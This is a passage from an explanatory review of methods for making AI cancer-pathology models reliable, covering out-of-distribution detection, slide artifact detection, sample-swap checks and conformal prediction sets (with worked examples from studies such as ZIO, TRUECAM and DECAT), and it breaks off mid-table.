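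D(z) = min_c √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

Here z is the slide's embedding and μ_c is the average embedding of class c. The matrix Σ records how widely each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A slide that differs from the class average by 5 on only the first number has a distance of 5, while the same difference on only the second gives a distance of 0.5, because the second number commonly varies by that much. Nearest-neighbour detectors instead use the distance to the k-th closest training slide, which suits classes whose slides form several clusters.

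Reconstruction methods work on the image itself, using a network trained to remove added noise from patches of normal tissue. The training patches contain no pen marks or folds, so the network restores these badly. The difference between the original and restored pixels is the novelty score. This score may also be high for unusual but healthy tissue and low for a subtle tumour.

The scores that take the least computation come from the classifier itself. Developers can use the top probability or the entropy, as they do for detecting errors. They can also use the highest raw score, called MaxLogit. It reflects the overall level of the raw scores, which the probabilities don't preserve. In the melanoma example, MaxLogit drops from 5 to −3.

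### A detector that needs one slide per class

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, describe a detector called ZIO, released in August 2026. It uses a foundation model that places images and text in the same embedding space. For each known class, ZIO averages the embedding of one example slide with the embedding of phrases that name the disease. A new slide's score is its similarity to the closest of these averages:

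s(x) = max_c zᵀw_c

where w_c is the average for class c and all embeddings have length one. A low score means the slide is unfamiliar. The team calls ZIO multimodal, but the text contains only the names of diseases and nothing about the patient.

The evaluation covered more than 14,700 slides from five public sources: TCGA, the tumour collections CPTAC and PLCO, the brain tumour atlas EBRAINS, and GTEx, which supplied lung tissue without cancer. In the main test, the familiar classes were the two common lung cancers. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar slides that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

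| Unfamiliar slides | Top probability | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma (CPTAC) | 84 | 89 | 33 | 5 |
| Colon cancer (PLCO) | 85 | 88 | 31 | 7 |
| Pancreatic cancer (CPTAC) | 79 | 81 | 51 | 19 |
| Breast cancer (TCGA) | 82 | 85 | 42 | 23 |
| Antibody-stained slides (PLCO) | 77 | 81 | 53 | 0.1 |

MaxLogit did about as well as top probability, so real networks evidently don't give unfamiliar tumours raw scores as low as those in the melanoma example.

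ZIO also let through 34% of melanomas and 38% of uterine cancers, even though its AUROC for them was 0.95 and 0.94. AUROC can be high despite these misses because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag far too many familiar slides. Suppose a clinic runs ZIO on 1,000 lung slides, 20 of which show breast cancer that has spread to the lung. If ZIO misses a quarter of the breast cancers, it catches 15 and lets 5 through. It also flags 5% of the 980 lung cancers, giving 49 false alarms.

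Unfamiliar tumours are harder to detect when they come from the same organ as the familiar ones. ZIO's AUROC was above 0.97 for lung tissue with benign changes such as fibrosis, but 0.87 for rare lung cancers such as small-cell carcinoma. The best of the five leading competing methods reached 0.80 on the rare cancers. When seven rare brain tumours were the familiar classes, 28% of slides showing the 118 other types were wrongly accepted as familiar.

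Results also depend on the foundation model and on which slide serves as the example. Replacing TITAN, which embeds whole slides, with CONCH, which embeds tiles, raised the share of CPTAC colon cancers let through from 6% to 80%. For melanoma, the share let through had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across random choices of example slide. In a test on brain tumours, using ten examples per class barely improved the average AUROC but made it much more stable, so a hospital that has ten slides per class should probably use them.

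The comparison may somewhat overstate ZIO's advantage. Kahya and colleagues gave every method the same embeddings, but the other methods first passed them through a small image network trained only to separate the two lung cancers. That training can discard the information that distinguishes a lung tumour from a breast tumour. A Mahalanobis distance measured directly on TITAN's embeddings would be a stronger baseline.

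### Rare findings in stomach and colon biopsies

*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) tested anomaly detection on the mix of diseases that a pathology department sees. In stomach and colon biopsies, ten common findings account for about 90% of cases. The team's remaining cases covered 56 diseases, many of them cancers.

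The best detector used outlier exposure. For the stomach, for example, the team trained a network to separate patches with common findings from patches of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver. The other organs stood in for the rare diseases, which the network never saw in training. The software scored each slide by averaging the highest 10% of its patches' novelty scores, so that healthy tissue would not mask a small tumour.

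On 2,173 slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, this method separated rare from common findings with an AUROC of 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. The best distance-based detector matched it for the stomach and was slightly worse for the colon, at 0.898. Cancers, including lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread, tended to get the highest scores.

In the colon, the detector did not recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, or intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection visible only as a thin fuzzy line of bacteria on the tissue surface. It also gave low scores to two kinds of colitis with very subtle changes. Pathologists usually need special stains to identify the infection and these forms of colitis.

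A few subtle conditions can force a safe threshold so low that the detector clears very few common cases. With the threshold set low enough to catch every rare finding, the detector could clear 36% of common stomach cases but only 4% of common colon cases. Excluding the two unrecognised conditions raised the colon figure to 22%. With all conditions included, a hospital that accepted missing 5% of rare findings could clear 73% of common stomach cases and 38% of common colon cases.

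Dippel and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that software could already diagnose up to a third of the common cases automatically without the risk of missing a rarer disease. They had 100 rare cases for each organ, and catching all 100 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. They also set the threshold using those same cases.

The detector transferred fairly well to a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, with AUROCs of 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. But the team had removed Munich slides with tears unlike those seen in Berlin, so a hospital that ran the detector on all its slides might get worse results.

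Tissue damage also raised the novelty score. In the Berlin slides, the AUROC for separating damaged areas from normal ones was 0.81 in the colon and 0.76 in the stomach, compared with about 0.91 for disease. The team takes this as evidence that damage had no major influence, but both figures are well above 0.5, so some flags will be caused by a bad slide rather than a rare disease.

### Damaged slides and unreliable scores

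Quality-control software looks for damage directly. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (August 2026) rebuilt a published reconstruction detector from its description and tested it on the original study's 24 slides.

The original study reported an F1 score of 0.784 for its detector, compared with 0.762 for GrandQC, a network trained on 420 slides with detailed labels for damage. In the new test, the rebuilt detector scored 0.688 and GrandQC scored 0.755. It is still unclear which is better, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.21, which includes zero. The rebuilt detector also learned from only 2,185 clean patches, compared with 63,000 in the original, which could explain part of its lower score.

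The interval is so wide because four of the 24 slides held 70% of the labelled damage that counted towards the score. The effective sample size shows how much this matters:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the area of labelled damage on slide i. If all 24 slides had equal areas, n_eff would be 24. If one slide held half the damage and the others shared the rest equally, it would be 3.8. The actual figure was 6.2, and the uncertainty on a single F1 score was about 0.19 either way. Many papers in this field rank methods by differences of 0.01 or 0.02.

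A small difference between two versions of one method can still be real when both succeed and fail on the same slides. An extra training step that pushes clean and damaged patches apart raised F1 from 0.673 to 0.688, and a second training run confirmed the gain. GrandQC was also clearly better than the rebuilt detector on three of the four kinds of damage. For example, it found 98% of the pen marks, compared with 53%.

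The study also found an error that doesn't show up in the usual scores. The software has to separate tissue from empty glass before it looks for damage, and the original description doesn't include the method for doing this. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used colour and brightness, as many tools do. But blur makes tissue paler and brighter, so it looks more like glass. This step discarded 41% of the labelled out-of-focus area, compared with 3% of the area with air bubbles. The detector found 89% of the blur in the area that was kept, but only 53% when the discarded areas counted as misses. A cancer model that removes blank glass in a similar way could discard a blurred piece of tumour and score the patient on the remaining tissue, without any warning.

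### Why novelty and error are different

A novelty detector can miss errors even if it identifies every unfamiliar slide. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have slides from a new scanner.

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar slide (flagged) | 80 | 20 |
| Familiar slide (not flagged) | 820 | 80 |

The detector separates unfamiliar from familiar slides perfectly, so its AUROC for novelty is 1. But it catches only 20 of the 100 errors, and 80 of its 100 flags are for correct diagnoses. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.56. The 80 errors it misses are on familiar slides, where the tissue was ambiguous or the model had learned something wrong. Detecting those errors requires a confidence score instead.

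If the 100 unfamiliar slides had shown new tumour types instead, every flag would have marked an error. Novelty scores tend to do worse than confidence scores on the ordinary mix of errors, as in Jaeger and colleagues' tissue benchmark and Liu and colleagues' tests of ACR on video. A hospital needs both kinds of score, and a developer should report separately how many unknown tumours and how many ordinary errors each catches.

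### When the inputs come from different patients

Each input to a multimodal model can look normal even when the inputs don't belong together. If a laboratory swaps the RNA samples of two lung cancer patients, both slides and both gene profiles are still typical of lung cancer. A detector that checks each input separately will pass all of them, and the fused model will base each prediction on one patient's slide and the other's RNA.

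Such mix-ups are uncommon but not negligible. *Detecting sample swaps in diverse NGS data types using linkage disequilibrium* (2020) reports mislabelled samples or ambiguous records in about 1% of datasets in ENCODE, a public sequencing collection that is not specific to cancer. *A Network Analysis of Multiple Myeloma Related Gene Signatures* found mismatches in 10 of 246 pairs of gene expression and gene copy-number profiles for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

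A joint check measures whether the inputs fit together. Suppose a slide score and a gene score each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A patient has a slide score of 1.5 and a gene score of −1.5. Neither score is unusual alone, but the Mahalanobis distance for the pair is 6.7, compared with 1.5 for a patient who scores 1.5 on both. If the correlation were 0.4, the distances would be 2.7 and 1.8, a difference that is much harder to act on. A joint check requires either a strong link between the inputs or many weaker ones.

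Some checks use simple facts that both inputs should share. For example, genes on the Y chromosome reveal a patient's sex. *Identification of sample annotation errors in gene expression datasets* describes a lung cancer patient recorded as male whose gene profile looked female. Repeating the test gave a very different profile, and the original matched another patient's almost exactly (a correlation of 0.993), so the laboratory had probably measured the other patient's sample twice. Zapukhlyak, Kindruk and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Organ-of-Origin Classification for Digital Pathology Quality Control*, trained a model that recognises the organ in under a second from a small preview of the slide. But neither check can detect a swap between two women with breast cancer.

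Molecular data allow a finer comparison. In *A probabilistic multi-omics data matching method for detecting sample errors*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2019) used biologically linked measurements. For instance, chemical marks called methylation near the start of a gene tend to reduce its activity. Their software correlates the linked measurements in two profiles and checks whether a patient's profiles match each other better than those of other patients. In TCGA breast cancer data, more than 99% of methylation and RNA pairs matched, as did 95% of pairs of RNA and microRNA (short molecules that regulate genes).

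A failed match doesn't prove a swap, because poor measurements can also prevent a match. In one comparison, only 59% of glioblastoma patients had matching profiles, which Lee and colleagues attributed to low-quality microRNA data. But they also found real swaps. For example, two breast cancer patients had older gene expression profiles that fitted all their other data only after the two profiles were exchanged. The public data used to build most multimodal cancer models therefore contain at least a few patients with someone else's measurements.

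Matching a slide to a gene profile is harder. The patent *Medical data checker based on machine learning*, by Modi, Garcia-Alcalde and colleagues, describes the basic procedure of predicting a biological property from the slide and then testing whether it is consistent with the patient's other data.

The closest test on cancer data appeared in October 2026, though it was not designed to find swaps. *VGL-stGen* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted a medical model that reads images and text to predict gene activity from lung tissue. For each of 459 TCGA patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the model listed 20 active genes in each of 112 small areas of the slide. The researchers turned each patient's lists into a predicted profile, then ranked all 459 measured RNA profiles by how well they matched it.

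The patient's own profile had a median rank of 29.5% from the top, compared with 50% for guessing. It was in the top 10% for 22% of patients. When the team shuffled the pairs, the median returned to near chance (48.3%). The rank did not get worse when they compared only patients from the same hospital (27.9%), so the match was not due only to features shared by a hospital's patients.

This signal is real but far too weak to find swaps. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients had someone else's RNA, and the hospital flagged every patient whose RNA profile on file fell outside the top 10%. It would catch about 9 of the 10 swaps but also flag about 772 patients whose data were correct.

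The TCGA test was hard because all the patients had the same type of cancer and the RNA came from a different piece of tissue than the slide. A swap between a lung cancer patient and a kidney cancer patient should be much easier to spot. The predictions were best for genes of immune cells and supporting tissue. For genes typical of tumour cells, the correlation with the measured values was only 0.09, no better than chance.

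Another option is to compare the predictions made from each input. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, 2026) builds on the observation that these predictions agree more often on familiar cases than on unfamiliar ones. That work uses video. In cancer data, the comparison can miss swapped samples. If two patients with adenocarcinoma have each other's gene data, the predictions from the slide and the genes will still agree on adenocarcinoma.

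## Can a model guarantee how often its answer set contains the truth?

Conformal prediction can guarantee how often a set of possible diagnoses contains the true one. If a hospital chooses 90%, the sets will contain the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be larger. Scores for confidence, disagreement and novelty offer no such guarantee, because the hospital has to pick its own cut-off and none of these scores limits how many errors will get past it.

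### From calibration cases to a set of answers

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. It needs calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whose data played no part in training. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

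1. Choose the target rate, 1 − α. For 90%, α is 0.10.
2. Run the model on the n calibration cases and give each one a score for how poorly the model's output fits the true diagnosis. A simple choice is one minus the probability of the true class.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, compute the same score for every class and keep the classes that score q or less.

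Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants its answer sets to contain the truth 90% of the time. The cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that score is 0.72, the set keeps every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. A slide with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for three tumour types gets a set of two types, and a slide with 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a set of one.

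If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however accurate the model is.

A 90% target needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 99% target needs 99, and a 99.9% target needs 999. With fewer cases, the cutoff falls beyond the end of the ranked list of calibration scores, so the set has to include every class.

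An accurate model can also produce empty sets. If the 90th smallest score were 0.40, a class would need a probability of at least 0.60 to enter the set, so the slide with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 would get no answer. The software should send such a case to a pathologist.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over both patients and the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, one hospital's actual coverage will usually be between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

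The guarantee doesn't apply to each individual patient. Zhou and colleagues note that one that did would generally require either strong assumptions or answer sets too large to be useful.

The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to each class separately either. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a common tumour and 50 have a rare one. If the sets contain the truth for 893 of the common cases and 7 of the rare ones, coverage is exactly 90%, yet the sets miss 86% of the rare tumours. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because coverage of ordinary moles was above it, while coverage of every other condition, including melanoma, was below.

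The coverage guarantee does not apply separately to sets with a single answer, which are the ones a hospital is most likely to act on. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class model and a 90% coverage target. The model could give 80 of 100 patients the right single answer, 10 the wrong one and 10 both answers. It could also give 90 patients both answers and 10 the wrong single answer. Coverage is 90% in both cases, but in the second, all the single-answer sets are wrong.

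They recommend a different procedure for hospitals that want to limit errors among definite answers. It looks for a confidence cut-off λ such that

P(answer is correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and the hospital also chooses how large a risk it accepts that the procedure itself fails. This can take a lot of data. On images of lymph nodes, the team could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

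### An early test on prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. They trained a model on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837 and tested it on 794 from the same laboratory and scanners. Without conformal prediction, the model was wrong about cancer in 14 of the 794. With conformal sets and a target of 99.9%, it was wrong in one. Another 175 biopsies (22%) got a set containing both "benign" and "cancer", so a pathologist has to decide.

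The team had too little calibration data to guarantee its target. It calibrated the two classes separately, which required 999 biopsies in each, but it had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. With samples of this size, the highest coverage that can be guaranteed is about 99.8% for benign tissue and 99.7% for cancer. One error in 794 is also consistent with these lower guarantees, so the practical result stands.

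On 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, the model alone made 44 errors. The conformal version made three errors but flagged 143 biopsies, or 80%. Among benign conditions that resemble cancer, it gave a single answer for only two biopsies, both wrong, and flagged the rest. The conformal version is much safer, but it saves the pathologist little work.

Answer sets were also less useful for grading. When they were meant to include the true grade 80% of the time, they missed it in 18% of cancers, close to the intended 20%, but only 37% of cancers got a single grade that was correct.

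### TRUECAM: four safeguards for lung slides

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with three other safeguards in a system called TRUECAM. (This is not the Zhang team that generated gene data from slides.) TRUECAM uses only slides to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. The team tested it on TCGA and on the outside collection of 416 patients that Dolezal and colleagues used.

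The first safeguard is a distance-aware classifier called a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. Ordinary networks can give two very different images nearly the same embedding. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can distort the distances between images, so unusual tissue is more likely to stay far from the training data. The last layer then assigns more uncertainty to images that are further away. On TCGA, accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network. On the outside patients, accuracy was 7.2% higher than with an ordinary network and 4.9% higher than with dropout.

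The second safeguard removes ambiguous tiles. The team sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their embeddings. One cluster came mostly from adenocarcinomas, another mostly from squamous carcinomas, and the third from both. They discarded the third, which held 66.7% of the tiles, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose by a further 2.8% on TCGA and 8.1% on the outside patients, while discarding the same number of tiles at random lowered it. A pathologist who looked at examples of the ambiguous tiles found inflamed normal lung, connective tissue or dead tissue. This is plausible because every tile inherits the diagnosis of its slide, even if it contains no tumour.

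The third safeguard is a detector that rejects slides that don't belong. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) tested it on 631 patients with cancers from outside the lung, about two-thirds of whom had bladder cancer. The detector separated these cancers from lung cancers with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the ordinary network. With the detector off and equal numbers of lung and non-lung patients, coverage fell to 47.8%, against a target of 95%.

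Coverage collapses because half of the patients don't have lung cancer, so no set can contain the truth for them, and 95% of the other half is 47.5% of all patients. The detector can fix this only by finding nearly all the foreign slides, but to catch 99% of them, it also had to reject 39% of the lung cancers.

TRUECAM therefore adds a correction called conformal risk control, which enlarges the sets to compensate for foreign slides the detector misses. With it, coverage stayed close to 95% across a wide range of mixtures. Larger sets still can't include "bladder cancer". They raise average coverage by including the right answer for more of the real lung cancers. A patient with a bladder tumour benefits only because a set with both answers goes to a pathologist. The 2026 version instead demonstrates the detector on slides of non-cancerous lung tissue, which a laboratory might well submit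 by mistake.

The fourth safeguard is abstention, which means TRUECAM gives no diagnosis when the conformal set contains both cancers. With a target of 95%, it abstained on about 15 TCGA patients, and the number of misdiagnosed patients fell from 14 to fewer than four, a drop of 72%. With a target of 99%, the drop was 93.8%.

Abstention explains only part of these good results. Fourteen errors at 84.3% accuracy imply a test set of roughly 90 patients. The improved classifier, with ambiguous tiles removed, would have made about nine errors in this group without abstaining. Abstention then removed about five more errors but required 15 reviews.

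Meeting the 99% target meant sending many more patients to a pathologist. The distance-aware classifier gave a correct single answer to seven more patients than the dropout version, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 23.4% increase. That works out to about 37 of 90 patients, so more than half must have gone to a pathologist. Removing ambiguous tiles did not increase the number of correct single answers at this target.

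### Sets from slides and gene data

Hu and colleagues, whose fusion results for breast and lung cancer were mixed, ran the most direct test on multimodal cancer models. They calibrated slide-only, gene-only and fused models on 1,000 patients and tested them on 300, with a target of 90% coverage. The table shows averages across all the models. The column for random sets, added for comparison, shows how many randomly chosen classes a set would need to reach the same coverage.

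| Task | Classes | Coverage | Average set size | Random sets | Sets with one class | Top answer right | Truth in set when top answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: loss of one DNA copy | 3 | 90.2% | 1.99 | 2.71 | 23.6% | 59.6% | 75.7% |
| Breast: subtype | 4 | 90.2% | 2.00 | 3.61 | 31.0% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 3 | 93.1% | 2.55 | 2.79 | 1.4% | 45.6% | 87.3% |
| Lung: tumour site | 3 | 91.5% | 2.51 | 2.75 | 3.3% | 44.4% | 84.8% |

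Hu and colleagues emphasise the last column, which they call the rescue rate, and describe the sets as "a meaningful safety net across all tasks". This is hard to accept for the lung tasks. The biopsy-site sets contained an average of 2.55 of the three possible answers, so they would usually include the right one simply because they included nearly every option. Only 1.4% of them gave a single answer.

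The rescue rate is high mainly because the team asked for 90% coverage. It follows from two other columns:

rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

For lung biopsy site, this formula gives (0.931 − 0.456)/(1 − 0.456) = 0.873, which matches the published figure. The formula also gives a less accurate model a higher rescue rate at the same coverage. For example, a model that guessed at random among three equally common classes would be right a third of the time, and with 90% coverage it would rescue 85% of its errors.

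Set size is a better guide to what the models learned. For breast cancer subtype, their sets needed two classes, compared with 3.6 for random choice. For the two lung tasks, the sets were only about a quarter of a class smaller than random choice would need. The lung labels may partly explain this. They were "upper lobe", "lower lobe" and "lung" with no lobe specified, and no model could reliably separate the third from the other two.

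Combining slides with gene data did not clearly make the sets more informative. On any one task, the average set size differed by less than half a class across the five model types. The calibration and test patients came from the same data, so the coverage figures confirm that the method works when its assumption holds but can't show how it would perform at another hospital.

Answer sets give only coarse information when there are few classes. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most of the sets contained both.

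### How the guarantee breaks

Exchangeability fails when new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients, for instance because their slides come from another hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on image patches from three of the five hospitals in CAMELYON17, the collection of lymph-node slides. The detector was right for 97.6% of patches from those three hospitals, and its answer sets reached their target there but fell short at the other two.

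Olsson and colleagues had found the same problem in prostate biopsies, where their answer sets missed the truth more often than intended on slides from a new scanner and from two outside laboratories. A statistical test could detect the change with 49 slides from the new scanner, and with 10 and 12 from the two laboratories.

Coverage can also fall when the slides look the same but the mix of diagnoses changes. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 98% of benign slides and 82% of malignant ones. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, coverage is 90%. At a referral centre where 80% of the slides are malignant, it is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82%, or about 85%. Mehrtens and colleagues confirmed the effect by resampling their original test images to change the share of each class, which alone broke the guarantee.

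The size of the coverage loss is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic, again with a target of 90%. Average coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% on a task about payment terms but stayed at 99.9% on one about sales offices. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift on all eight tasks, so they couldn't distinguish the collapse from the harmless cases.

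In the worst tasks, the sets also got smaller as coverage fell. This is a silent failure, because the model would have looked more certain to a user while its sets contained the truth less often. Lee found that coverage tended to fall most in models that relied heavily on a single feature. That link was strong only for a type of decision-tree model and weak for neural networks, which most multimodal cancer models use, so it may not apply to cancer models dominated by one modality.

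### Recalibrating on local cases

The obvious fix is to compute a new threshold from the hospital's own patients. In the earlier example, suppose the 90th smallest score among 99 local cases is 0.88 instead of 0.72. The sets then include every class with a probability of at least 0.12, so the slide with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gets all three tumour types. Recalibration restores coverage by making the sets larger, but it doesn't improve the model's predictions for the new hospital's slides.

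Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at the two new hospitals by recalibrating with 1,000 local images. But the images were small patches from a collection with only 50 annotated slides, so patches from the same slide probably ended up in both the calibration and test sets. A hospital that has to cover new patients should count its calibration data in patients, because 1,000 patches from ten slides provide far less information than data from 1,000 patients.

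Hospitals also change their scanners and stains, and each change may require another round of calibration. Lee tested a method that continually adjusts the threshold as true answers come in. It recovered much of the lost coverage, but on one task with 459 classes, the answer sets grew to contain 74–89% of the classes. If a cancer model predicts relapse or survival, the true answers can also take years to arrive.

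### Separate thresholds for each class

Olsson and colleagues used class-wise calibration, which computes a separate threshold from the calibration cases of each class and compares each possible answer with the threshold for its class. The guarantee then holds within every class, including rare diagnoses. It also holds if the classes become more or less common, as long as the slides within each class look the same as before.

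A single threshold for all outcomes can give high overall coverage and still miss most cases of a rare outcome. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in hospital from records of the first day in intensive care. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so a model could get close to 90% coverage by answering "survives" for everyone. With one of their models, the sets had an overall coverage of 89.5%, but they included "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died.

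Calibrating by outcome and predicted risk together raised coverage among the patients who died to 90.8%. But 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both outcomes, which gives a doctor no information. Adjusting the threshold can't compensate for a model that predicts poorly which patients will die.

Calibration cases are also scarce for rare cancers. Nine are enough for a formal 90% guarantee, but the threshold is then the highest of the nine scores, so a single odd slide can make the sets very large. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with plenty of extra labelled cases should use them to improve the classifier rather than for calibration.

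### Auditing the model before building the sets

Zhou and colleagues use the extra cases to train a second model that predicts when the first one is wrong. This audit model can use the image, the first model's confidence and measures of how unusual the case is. It serves a similar purpose to Bonnier's error detector, but it learns from local cases, and Zhou and colleagues use its output to construct the conformal sets.

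The hospital splits its labelled local cases into two groups and trains the audit model on the first. Suppose the original model gives a slide a 0.98 chance of showing a tumour, but the audit model estimates that this answer has a 0.70 chance of being right. With two classes, the procedure replaces the probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 with 0.70 and 0.30. It then uses the revised probabilities to calibrate the threshold on the second group. The overall guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor, because the threshold comes from cases that the audit model did not train on.

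The team tested this on CAMELYON17, with a target population that took 90% of its images from the hospital that supplied the original model's training images and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 labelled images from this mixture. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal sets fell well short of that on images where the original model was unreliable. The overall figure hid this shortfall because easy images outnumbered difficult ones. Audited sets contained the correct answer for more of the difficult images and were about as small on average.

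The experiment is also relevant to the question Mehrtens and colleagues raise. Retraining the classifier on the new images produced sets that were too large and did not distinguish easy images from hard ones, so auditing seems the better use of a few hundred labelled cases. However, the experiment used small image patches from one pair of hospitals, and the team had to use the model's accuracy on similar images to estimate which images were unreliable. Hospitals with very few labelled cases may not be able to train a useful audit model.

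### Separate thresholds when an input is missing

A missing modality breaks exchangeability much as a new scanner does. If every calibration patient had both a slide and gene data, the threshold reflects how well the model performs with both, and it will usually be too strict for patients with only a slide.

Moayedikia therefore computes a separate threshold for each combination of available inputs. Suppose the threshold in the running example is 0.72 for patients with complete data and 0.86 for those without gene data. The slide with 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 then gets two answers at the first threshold and all three at the second, so the doctor can see how much less specific the result is without the gene test. On non-medical benchmarks, this approach kept coverage at its target for every combination of inputs. Moayedikia presents it as part of a new fusion design, but the guarantee comes from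 the separate thresholds, which a hospital could add to any fused model. The fusion design can only make the sets smaller or more informative.

*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that predict a number instead of a class, and can also group cases by how much the inputs disagree. It cites earlier work showing that coverage can fail for particular patterns of missing data even when overall coverage looks right. That work proposed hiding values in complete records to create more examples of each pattern. A hospital could do the same by hiding some patients' gene data. As with the earlier experiments that removed data artificially, the result would be reliable only if patients without gene data resemble those who have it.

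You et al. tested separate thresholds on records with real missing data. They used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals with at least 500 records each, and a second dataset from a single hospital. Their method picks one measurement whose availability varies a lot between hospitals, then calibrates separate thresholds for patients with and without it. In all six comparisons, coverage in the worse-covered group was closer to the 90% target than with a single threshold, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

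The benefit was smaller when the team looked at each test hospital in the 82-hospital dataset separately, and for one of the three models it became a slight loss, though chance could explain that. Pooling hospitals can hide errors that cancel out. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure meets a 90% guarantee, but patients at the first hospital get less than that. Grouping patients by predicted risk also did better than grouping them by the missing measurement when the team checked a wide range of other measurements.

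None of the studies described here tested these methods for missing inputs on cancer patients, and finding enough calibration cases would be a serious obstacle. With three inputs and three tumour types, a separate threshold for each tumour type and each of the seven combinations of inputs would require 21 groups. At 100 patients per group, that is 2,100 patients with confirmed diagnoses. A hospital could start with two groups, patients with and without gene data, and add class-wise thresholds only for the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

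## How can a hospital check a model before and during use?

Confidence scores, disagreement between models, novelty detectors and answer sets all flag possible errors one patient at a time. They can miss a fault that affects the whole model, because each error then looks like an ordinary confident prediction.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict high tumour mutation burden on 500 melanomas, 80% of which have it, and 500 thyroid cancers, 4% of which do. The model learns only to tell the two cancers apart. It gives every melanoma a score of 0.80 and every thyroid cancer a score of 0.04, so its AUROC is 0.89 and its scores are calibrated. In a melanoma clinic, every patient gets 0.80 and one prediction in five is wrong. No score is near 0.50, the slides look like ordinary melanomas, and a second model trained on the same patients would probably give similar scores. The clinic can find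 the fault only by looking at many patients together, for example by calculating the AUROC among melanomas alone, which is 0.50.

### DECAT: what has the whole model learned?

DECAT, the method that an AstraZeneca team proposed in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, looks for such faults without knowing which confounder to expect. For one prediction task and one modality, it sorts the model's signal into four scenarios:

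- Shared signal also appears in another modality and stays stable across groups of patients.
- Spurious signal comes from a batch effect, a hospital artefact or a stand-in such as cancer type.
- Modality-specific signal is stable but appears in only one modality.
- No signal means that the embedding contains nothing useful for the task.

When the evidence is too weak for any of these, DECAT returns "indeterminate".

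The developer needs three groups of patients whose data were not used in training: a reference group and two others, B and C. A simple classifier learns the task from the reference group's embeddings and scores every patient on a scale. DECAT then computes five metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Role in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A_norm | How much more similar slide and gene embeddings are within a patient than between patients | Required for "shared" |
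| B_norm | Whether a patient looks equally close to a reference pattern from either modality | None, reported only |
| Δ_shared | AUROC from the shared part of the embedding minus AUROC from the modality-specific part | Separates "shared" from "modality-specific" |
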